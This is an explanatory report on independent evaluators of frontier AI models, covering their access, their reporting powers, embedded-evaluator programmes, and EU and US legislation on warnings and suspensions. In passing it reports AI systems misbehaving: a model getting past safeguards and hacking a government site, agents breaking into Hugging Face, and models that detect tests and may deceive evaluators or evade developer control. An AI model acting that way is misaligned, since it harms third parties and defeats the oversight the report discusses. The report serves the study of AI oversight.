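# Expert Evaluators of Frontier AI: Their Authority over Deployment and Their Duties of Disclosure

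## What evaluator bodies are and what powers they can hold

An evaluator body is an organisation or panel outside an AI company that assesses the company's systems or its safety practices. Some are nonprofits, some are firms and some belong to governments. They test the most capable systems for dangerous abilities, often before customers get them, and pass their findings to the company, to officials or to the public. Very few have any say over whether a system is used or sold. The company that builds it, the developer, makes those decisions unless a law provides otherwise. Legislators, developers and political philosophers disagree about whether and how far that should change.

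"Frontier" AI means the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, such as those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They write software, answer scientific questions and work as agents, carrying out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Lawmakers usually define them by the amount of computation used in training. California's frontier AI law of 2025 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, while the European Union's AI Act presumes a "systemic risk" above 10^25. The US administration's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 instead relies on a classified test of a model's ability to attack computer systems. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the order contains no public definition of a "covered frontier model", and that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models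 meet it.

Deployment means putting a system to use. It is internal when the company's own staff or software use the system, and public when customers do. A system can cause harm before either kind of deployment. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* describes an incident that came to light in September 2026, in which an OpenAI model got past its safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website for health statistics. An evaluator body whose powers began at public release would have been too late to prevent this.

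### What an evaluation examines

Evaluators look at what a system can do, how well its safeguards hold, and how the developer runs its safety work. The first joint test by the American and British government institutes, in late 2024, covered the capabilities and safeguards of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that the model completed 90% of the cybersecurity tasks at non-expert level and 36% of those at apprentice level. It did worse than human experts on biological research questions, though with bioinformatics tools it sometimes did better. The institutes tested the safeguards with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to answer what its developer has trained it to refuse, and the model gave "answers that should have been prevented". These scores are long out of date, but cyber and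 biological capabilities remain central to government testing.

Evaluators of company practice check whether a developer's controls exist and work. On September 29, 2026, six technology companies signed a voluntary, one-page White House accord that calls for this kind of check. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the companies promise internal controls on their models, an internal team to make sure the controls operate, and outside audits and evaluations. They agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and aim to have an independent committee of each company's board review compliance by the end of January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

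How much an evaluation reveals depends on what the evaluator is allowed to see. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight correctly. An evaluator who could see only the agent's outputs would pass it, because only the full record of its steps would show whether it made a serious mistake along the way.

### Four kinds of evaluator body

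Nonprofit and commercial evaluators work at the developer's invitation. The best-known is METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, and it has been open about the limits of its early work. It tested GPT-4 and Claude before their release, and later objected when people called these tests audits. METR worked under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to share its findings outside the companies, and no one had formally committed to using the results in deciding on release. According to OpenAI's documentation, the testers could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further for particular tasks) and did not have access to the final version.

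Those were pilots, and the practice has since grown. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators and have pledged to admit embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. But the companies can still limit evaluators' access and do without their evaluations, as the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* notes.

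Government institutes have public money and, in Britain at least, influence with ministers, but they too need developers' consent to access models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the most powerful models before release, but no statute entitles it to do so. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* summarises a parliamentary inquiry which concluded that the institute's work depends on voluntary cooperation. The inquiry listed the lack of statutory powers to access models among ten weaknesses in British safeguards. The MPs want a regulator separate from AISI, with legal powers to pause training and to delay or prohibit deployment.

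AISI still has influence. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that AISI's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and that the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow louder. That description is fair, because AISI needs the goodwill of the companies it tests.

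The American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. It was called the AI Safety Institute under Biden and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. It took its present name after President Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out its mandate, which is to serve as industry's main contact in the government for testing, make voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, with a focus on cyber, biological and chemical risks. The centre must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", which is an odd task for a testing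 body.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has a weaker legal basis than its role suggests. According to Transformer in mid-2026, no statute set out the centre's responsibilities, and neither the rest of the government nor the developers had any legal duty to listen to it. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) covers its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for testing before and after deployment. In May, the Commerce Department removed the section describing such agreements from its website without explanation.

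A bill would give the centre a basis in law. Roll Call (2026) reported in June that the House Science Committee had backed it unanimously, with $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. The bill would require the Commerce Secretary to establish the centre within NIST within 60 days of enactment (House Science Committee, 2026). Both chambers of Congress must pass it before it takes effect, and it would mostly make the centre's existing role more secure. In November the Associated Press found that the centre still had no permanent head. Two anonymous former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared political interference with the findings, while others thought that closeness to the president might bring the centre prominence and money.

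The European Union's AI Act establishes a scientific panel of independent experts. The panel can send the European Commission's AI Office a formal alert about a general-purpose model without any developer's permission.

Auditors registered under state law would be private bodies like METR, but they would be listed on a public register. Among the states, public debate about this idea has gone furthest in California. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits by AI evaluators, and that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. A federal draft, the Great American AI Act, offers one possible design. The American centre would license private verification organisations, and each frontier developer would have to engage one but would have no duty to follow its recommendations.

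### Four powers

The power to inspect is the right to examine a system and the records that document it, and to question the staff who can explain it. The power to report is the right to publish the inspection's findings, but it gives the evaluator no say over what happens next. The power to trigger is the right to start a procedure that requires a public authority (a government department, regulator or court with legal power to act) to consider acting. The authority may still decide to do nothing.

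A veto is the power to stop a deployment, and it takes two forms. In one, the developer can deploy until the body objects. In the other, the developer needs the body's approval first, so a slow or understaffed body stops the deployment without making a decision.

Each power is more useful with the one below it, but evaluators do not always have both. In its early pilots, for example, METR could inspect but not report.

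| Body | Inspect | Report | Trigger | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and other invited evaluators | By agreement with the developer | As far as the agreement allows | No | No |
| UK AISI | By voluntary agreement | To government and the public | No | No |
| US CAISSI | By voluntary agreement | To officials; to the public if the administration permits | No | No |
| EU scientific panel | Through the Commission | To the AI Office | Yes | No |
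| State-registered auditors | As far as the statute provides | To the client and anyone the statute names | Only if the statute obliges an authority to respond | Only if release depends on passing the audit |

### From a test to a decision

Governments can stop a deployment even where their evaluators cannot. In 2026 the US administration imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Transformer's reconstruction of the episode shows that the decision was only loosely connected to the testing.

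The centre's agreements with developers are voluntary, so a developer can prevent a finding by refusing access. In this case the centre, then called CAISI, did get access and seems to have tested the model days before it went offline. Its head, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on the technical capabilities. After that, the finding could affect the decision only if more senior officials were receptive to it. The Commerce Department had formal authority over the decision, but Transformer describes the real contest as one between people with access to the president, including former AI adviser David Sacks, chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Any of them could argue for a course that the tests did not support. Bessent and Wiles later pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on reopening access. The centre's evaluations appear to have had little influence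 on any of this, but the extent is uncertain because the account of these private deliberations relies partly on unnamed sources.

The last step is publication, which the administration had the power to block. In June it barred the centre from publishing its model assessments. The ban either had exceptions or was later partly lifted, since NIST's page for the renamed centre carries a notice of its assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released that month. NIST has since listed new guidance from the centre on responding to incidents in training and evaluation. For American models, some outside findings reach the public through the developer's documents. The documents for Mythos, Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI.

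Executive Order 14409 sets up a more regular process for models that meet its classified threshold. Under the order, the government asks participating developers for access for up to 30 days before they first release a model to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. This process is also voluntary, and the public cannot easily judge it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had not released the testing framework it completed in August.

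### Being right and being entitled to decide

Suppose a structural engineer visiting a friend notices a crack in the balcony next door and correctly concludes that the balcony will fall within a month. She has no authority to order the neighbours off it. The city's building inspector does, even though he knows less about concrete and may misjudge the crack.

The inspector has authority, a recognised power to make decisions that others must follow, whereas the engineer has only competence. Legitimacy is the moral right to hold power over others, and neither competence nor legal authority guarantees it. For example, an inspector who had bribed his way into the post could still sign valid orders. Accountability means having to explain one's decisions to someone who can impose a consequence. The inspector is accountable because the balcony's owner can appeal against his order and the city can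 dismiss him. The engineer answers to nobody for her opinion, but this does little harm as long as nobody has to follow it.

Under the parliamentary committee's division of the work in Britain, AISI would supply technical evidence, a regulator would enforce the rules, and ministers, because they answer to Parliament, would decide what risks society should accept. In the Mythos case, the Commerce Department had the legal authority, but the public had little means of holding anyone accountable for how officials used it. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice complained more generally to the Associated Press that such consequential decisions need a public explanation and are not getting one.

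### Five views

One view is that evaluators should inspect and publish freely, while developers decide whether to deploy and take the blame for that decision. Others want evaluators' warnings to go to a public authority, which would have to consider them and decide. A third group wants a specialist body to approve each deployment in advance, much as medicines regulators approve drugs. Critics object on democratic grounds that knowing the most about a risk doesn't give anyone the right to impose it on others or forbid them from taking it, and that such choices belong to people whom citizens can remove from office. Others reject any outside veto because they think the power to block a system makes error, delay and capture more likely, capture being when a supervisor comes to serve the companies it supervises.

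## The view that evaluators should inspect and report while developers decide

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay arguing that AI companies should improve their models more slowly. As a first step, he wanted every frontier company to embed a team of evaluators and give them ongoing, "employee-like access". He pledged that Anthropic would do this whether or not its rivals did. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes this pledge before attacking it. The evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess alignment, meaning how far a model does what people intend. They would examine the training process as well as finished models, but would have no say over deployment.

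Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised similar access. Satya Nadella of Microsoft also welcomed the idea, but AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that he cautioned against letting a handful of entities control oversight.

These pledges leave both the decision and the blame with developers. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, is less keen on slowing down, but he also places this responsibility on developers. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes him telling a September conference that a company should not release a product if it lacks confidence in the product's safety.

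### The case for embedding

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer from the evaluator Apollo Research, examines the dangers of internal deployment, when staff and other AI systems have privileged access to a new model whose work may include AI research. One danger is that the company loses control of the system. This became much harder to dismiss as hypothetical in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test.

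Outsiders who come in after an incident have little time to understand it. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach first got two days on site and eventually six. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. A team already inside the company would know its systems and could start reading sooner.

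Embedding also helps with a weakness of conventional tests. Some models can tell a test from real use and adjust their behaviour, which is called evaluation awareness. A model that could do this and could also deceive might look harmless in tests and act differently after deployment (Apollo Research, 2026). Apollo recommends deeper access, including "white-box" access to the model's internal workings. An evaluator who can examine those workings, and the training that produced them, depends less on how the model behaves under test. Apollo does this work and would benefit from such access, but the problem affects any evaluator who sees only outputs.

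A developer may have good evidence that a model is safe and good reasons not to publish it, because the evidence would help competitors or attackers. Apollo Research, in its case for third-party reviews of training, argues that an outside party can review the sensitive material and publish only the conclusion. It adds that evaluators can build expertise in detecting scheming (a model's covert pursuit of aims its developer doesn't share) and spread the effort over several companies. But Apollo also concedes that developers have far more context on their own training runs than outsiders could feasibly acquire. If knowledge matters most, that is a reason to leave the decision with developers.

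Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives much the same explanation for granting evaluators access. The company wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions, but it regards some information about computing power and training as too sensitive to share. It hopes evaluators will come to understand its systems as well as it does.

Publication is supposed to put pressure on developers. Customers, investors and legislators can read an unfavourable report, and the developer then has to explain why it went ahead. For example, METR published two reports on Anthropic on the same day in November 2026. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning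 threshold. The second report was *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR concluded that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

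Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied publicly within hours. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised a report on where the company stood under its own safety policy. He also stressed that the work on acceleration began before the embedded programme and was separate from it. Anthropic was preparing to list its shares, which probably gave it an extra reason to answer. But METR's review appeared almost four months after the July date its findings applied to, so any pressure it created could affect only later decisions.

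The last argument is that a voluntary arrangement can start quickly, without waiting for political institutions. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares those institutions to Treebeard, the tree-creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. METR had staff inside Anthropic by October 15, about a month after the pledge.

### The White House accord

The accord that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed with President Trump on September 29 takes the same approach. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the wording. The accord opens with the principle that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. An outside auditor assesses whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended" and reports to an independent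 committee of the board, which must see that the company fixes any problems.

This role is modest, because an auditor could confirm that a control works as the company intended without asking whether the company should have intended something stricter. The accord's four steps do not include publishing the auditor's reports, and they do not guarantee auditors the access an employee has. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord also creates no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The companies are to meet regularly and work out standards among themselves.

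IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes one sentence about going beyond voluntary promises: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

### Five conditions for credible embedding

Six days after Amodei's essay, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They include Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. Staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio also signed, all in a personal capacity, so some signatories were setting conditions for work that their own employers would go on to do. They want embedding at every frontier company, on at least these terms:

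1. Evaluators are meaningfully independent. They keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. No frontier company owns or governs them, does other significant business with them, or makes payment depend on what they find.
2. Each company embeds several organisations with expertise in different risks, and lets them say where they disagree with one another or with its employees.
3. Evaluators are open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They can speak promptly and without filtering to the company's board, and can publish subject to limited redactions.
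4. The company does not retaliate against evaluators, in court or otherwise, for unflattering conclusions or reasonable choices of method. Their funding is secure enough to survive such conclusions.
5. Evaluators see what the company's own highly privileged employees see when they assess similar risks, apart from sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties. They can also talk candidly, one to one, with the relevant staff.

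A company could meet all five conditions and still deploy a model against the evaluators' advice. The direct line to the board is the closest the letter comes to giving them influence over a decision, because directors can overrule executives who want to launch. The signatories don't regard this as sufficient oversight. They want conditions like these codified and enforced, and they describe embedding as a complement to greater public transparency and broader access for independent researchers.

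### Whom Anthropic lets in

Six METR employees now have office space and company hardware at Anthropic. They have roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, though it can require narrowly defined redactions.

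The restriction on architectural details is the most likely to affect an evaluation. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks because the evaluators may also work for other developers. The company says it will generally try to share these details, after internal approval, when there is a strong enough reason. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. The team must keep what it learns confidential, even from METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects.

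Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

- In the first tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish.
- In the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public.
- In the third, they have similar publication rights and the access of an employee. METR is in this tier.

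SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier. It has published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after this review. It is also in early discussions with Hugging Face.

The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting company Accenture, on September 18. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards, try to provoke misbehaviour and assess alignment. Anthropic promised access "comparable to an employee's", ITPro reported, but admitted that the details were unsettled. A month later, Reuters reported that all of Anthropic's partnerships except METR's were at an early stage, with more limited access. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop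 AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture also runs a joint business group with Anthropic. That arrangement is hard to reconcile with the letter's first condition.

So "embedded evaluator" covers quite different arrangements, even within one company. METR's terms come closest to what Amodei promised, while SecureBio's are more like those of a reviewer whom a company invites to comment on a chapter.

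### OpenAI's four assessors

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's post, which promises access to some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on the task. These include source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different points in training). The newsletter thezvi describes the tasks in more detail.

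| Assessor | Subject of the first assessment | Announced length |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | None given |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Six weeks |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | None given |

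Apollo's team of six has the most clearly defined question. It will examine four claims: that training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable. An evaluator with only a test version of the model could not check the claim about internal use. Apollo will publish two reports, including an account of any questions it could not assess.

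METR will look at a single run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Within that run it can set its own priorities and search for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this is less than the broad survey of misalignment METR proposed in October. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on the two organisations agreeing on its scope.

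Transluce will review OpenAI's own safety assessments. It gets access to selected models, the company's alignment evaluations and their results, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its systems are safe. The two organizations plan a further assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027.

Goodfire's work is harder to describe as outside oversight. Its researchers will help monitor and debug training runs and will share their findings mainly with OpenAI's staff, although Goodfire will publish some. To thezvi this "seems a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI". The work may well make models safer, but the public will probably learn more about OpenAI from the other three.

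### Altman's pledge and OpenAI's terms

OpenAI's assessors have much less freedom to question staff than an employee, who can simply ask a colleague why the team dropped a test. Apollo may talk to people on a list that OpenAI has approved. If anyone else contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Transluce can speak only to researchers OpenAI has approved in advance. Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI, reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves the individual members of the assessors' teams.

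Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work. She argued that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. Someone who doesn't know a problem exists can't request the documents about it.

The sharpest criticism came from three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. They have reason to resent the company, but they also know how it treats outsiders. One of them, Tomek Korbak, was OpenAI's technical contact for the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Another, Mikita Balesni, recalled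 watching auditors negotiate for small improvements in access during the week he left. He said nobody he asked at the company had a good answer for why they were negotiating when Altman had already promised employee-like access.

OpenAI replies that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and they can use a procedure to get a statement from the company about something they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, OpenAI's frontier assurances lead, said the assessors would have deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

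The lack of a common standard doesn't help OpenAI much here, because Altman himself set the standard of employee-like access, and short projects with approved contacts don't meet it. Amodei's version of the job also included reporting incidents and verifying that a company keeps its safety commitments, but, as thezvi points out, none of the four assessments tests whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. OpenAI says the programme supports its commitments under the White House accord, and it plausibly does, since the accord requires much less.

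Even so, the programme will give outsiders evidence about unreleased models that they could not otherwise get. Nathan Calvin criticised METR's assignment as extremely narrow, but considered the projects reasonable collaborations if they turn out to be a first step.

### When a developer says no

A developer can deploy a model despite a critical report, and it can stop giving the evaluators access. Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic, in large part because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has there. He also considers METR too small for the task and too close to the company socially.

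Amodei's essay cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent, but Gyges rejects the comparison. A bank cannot dismiss its government supervisors, and they belong to an authority that can order it to change course, whereas METR's team can only publish. Anthropic admits that the parallel is imperfect, Clubic notes, but bankers listen to supervisors because the authority behind them can give such orders.

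A developer would rarely need to expel an evaluator. Transluce's first project at OpenAI ends after six weeks and Apollo's after four months. If OpenAI disliked the results, it could decline to arrange another project. It could also avoid an awkward finding by keeping the subject out of scope. Huo describes the relationship between evaluators and companies as lopsided, with no uniform rules to correct it.

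Supporters of embedding can reply that voluntary pilots create norms which a law can later adopt. Lawmakers writing an access rule in the summer of 2026 would have had little to copy, but they can now see which information Anthropic withholds from METR, how it separates the embedded team from METR's other staff, and where OpenAI's list of approved contacts hinders evaluators. The letter's signatories point to the AEF-1 standard, an existing set of terms that evaluators have begun to adopt. Pilots also give critics something to compare with a company's promises. OpenAI's programme drew complaints largely because Altman had promised more.

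The terms developers offer evaluators can improve under this kind of scrutiny. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI at first sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, but a person familiar with the negotiations said Anthropic had become more open as the talks went on. Apollo Research considers it essential that many developers admit evaluators, because evaluators can't spread their expertise across the industry if only one does.

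But norms can also settle on weak terms. Two months after the pledges, OpenAI's terms were weaker than those Anthropic had given METR, and the accord, which all six companies signed, was weaker than either. If Congress copied the accord into law, the standard for every company would be the one set by those that had conceded least. Each company would need an outside auditor but could still choose the auditor and decide how much to disclose.

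Lawmakers can learn from pilots how much access is workable, how much staff time it takes and how often it leads to leaks. But pilots can't show how a company behaves when it has to keep evaluators it wants gone, because access is still voluntary. The reply is therefore a good reason to run pilots now, but companies can end them until a legislature takes away that power. Transluce's second assessment may at least make it easier to tell when a company has ignored a warning, because OpenAI intends to give Transluce information on how evaluation results affect decisions to release a model.

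## The view that evaluators' warnings should go to a public authority that decides

Many supporters of AI legislation want evaluators to establish what a model can do and how likely it is to cause harm, and an office answerable to voters or the courts to decide whether to stop it. Americans divide responsibility for hurricanes in a similar way. Government forecasters estimate where a storm will land and how strong it will be, and a governor or mayor decides whether to order an evacuation. The forecasters know far more about storms, but an evacuation empties hospitals and closes businesses, and voters can remove an official who misjudges whether the danger justifies it.

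A coalition asked the US Senate for much of this on September 16, 2026, four days after Amodei published his essay. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies, want mandatory independent audits and binding safety standards set by the government rather than AI companies. They welcomed the companies' promises of access but objected that these "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

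The main argument for having evaluators warn and a public authority decide is that coercive power should be accountable to the public. An order to suspend a model can ruin a product launch and cut off customers who depend on the model. If a minister or department head gives the order, the legislature can question that person, a court can overturn the decision, and voters can turn out the government. An evaluator such as METR is not elected, so voters cannot remove it if they object to its decisions.

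The authority may also know things the evaluator doesn't, such as whether a hostile state is preparing to use a capability, or whether banks have already fixed the flaw that a model exploits. And leaving the decision to the authority lets evaluators warn sooner, because an evaluator whose report would automatically halt a launch has a strong reason to wait until she is certain.

Under this arrangement, an official can ignore a good warning, or act on a bad one, for political reasons. A law can limit this by specifying what the authority must do when it receives a warning. The statutes and bills of 2026 mostly define the evaluator's duties carefully but are much vaguer about the authority's.

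### The EU's scientific panel

The EU AI Act already contains a procedure of this kind. The Commission has had the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. Under Article 68, it selects a scientific panel of experts with up-to-date technical knowledge. They must be independent of AI developers, publicly declare their interests and take no instructions from anyone.

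Article 90 allows the panel to send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The panel needs only a reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level", or that it meets the Act's criteria for systemic risk. The alert must describe the facts and give reasons. The article sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage, and does not require the risk to be imminent.

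The Commission decides what happens next. It may demand documents under Article 91. Under Article 92 it may evaluate the model, if necessary with access to the source code, and it can appoint outside experts, including members of the panel, to do so. If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, Article 93 lets the Commission request that the developer reduce that risk. The Commission can also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before making a request, it may open a "structured dialogue", in which the developer can offer commitments that the Commission may make binding.

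A developer that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

Article 90 sets no deadline for the panel to issue an alert or for the Commission to respond. It also allows only the panel to issue alerts. If METR or Apollo found something alarming while working inside a company, it would have to persuade the panel or the AI Office to take up the matter, and its contract with the company might restrict what it could tell them.

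### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Lori Trahan (Democrat) and Jay Obernolte (Republican) introduced a much more detailed American bill on July 23, 2026. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that they published in June and then split up so that several committees could work on it.

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have the warnings come from private evaluators. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license them after finding them independent of the AI industry. Only "very large" developers, those that over three years took in more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion developing AI, would have to hire one. The evaluator would get unredacted records and access to staff and systems. At least every six months, it would report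 to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not delay bad news.

Licensed evaluators would judge whether the largest companies' safety practices are good enough. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that somewhat smaller developers would need only an auditor to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks.

An evaluator must go to the Secretary of Commerce if it determines that a model poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" and that the developer's precautions are inadequate. It has to do this as soon as practicable, and within 72 hours at most. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

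- The model helps someone develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, with assistance that is not publicly available.
- Without meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

"Imminent" means present or impending, which leaves room for argument.

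The 72 hours start when the evaluator makes its determination, and the bill doesn't limit how long the evaluator can take to make it. Developers face a stricter test when they report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model, because their 72 hours start as soon as they know enough to reasonably believe an incident has happened. Lawmakers could apply the same test to evaluators.

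The bill also separates facts from values less neatly than the argument for dividing the work suggests. It defines adequate precautions as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An evaluator therefore has to weigh benefits against possible deaths before its duty to warn arises, which is a judgment the argument would leave to the public authority.

Once warned, the Secretary can suspend or restrict the model's development, deployment or internal use. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but can overrule them. A provisional order requires only a preliminary determination that the risk exists. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too pressing. The order can last at most 45 days. A final order requires a written finding with its factual basis. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by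 making a new finding. Violating an order carries a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators face up to ten years in prison.

The developer has ten days to apply for a hearing, at which the Secretary must show adequate evidence for the provisional order. The Secretary appoints the hearing officer, if there is one, and must decide within 30 days. Except on constitutional claims, no court can review a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one. The federal district court in Washington, D.C., can then set the final order aside if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful, and the losing side can appeal. The order stays in force throughout unless the court suspends it.

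Congress would receive a copy of every order within three days, and the Secretary would have to publish final orders, with redactions. No federal official, including the president, could use any other procedure to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would have made the export controls on Mythos and Fable unenforceable if they had been imposed because of such a risk.

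But the Secretary has no deadline for acting on an evaluator's warning. The bill requires only that the evaluator refer the matter "for consideration".

### Anthropic's draft

In October, Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating a draft bill of its own, which would leave the decision to a judge. Politico obtained the text, and other outlets have relied largely on its report.

According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess developers and their models. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the outcome. An evaluator that found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of completing its assessment. Such a risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls,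 and the threshold is again more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

Commerce could not stop the model by itself, but it could ask a judge of the federal district court in Washington to do so. No other part of the government could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use.

Accounts differ on whether a warning would oblige Commerce to go to court. CNA reports that the department could do so, while Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* describes a duty to bring the evidence before a judge. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* says Commerce has to ask a judge because it cannot act unilaterally, which likely explains the difference. On that reading, officials would need a judge to act on a warning but could still ignore it.

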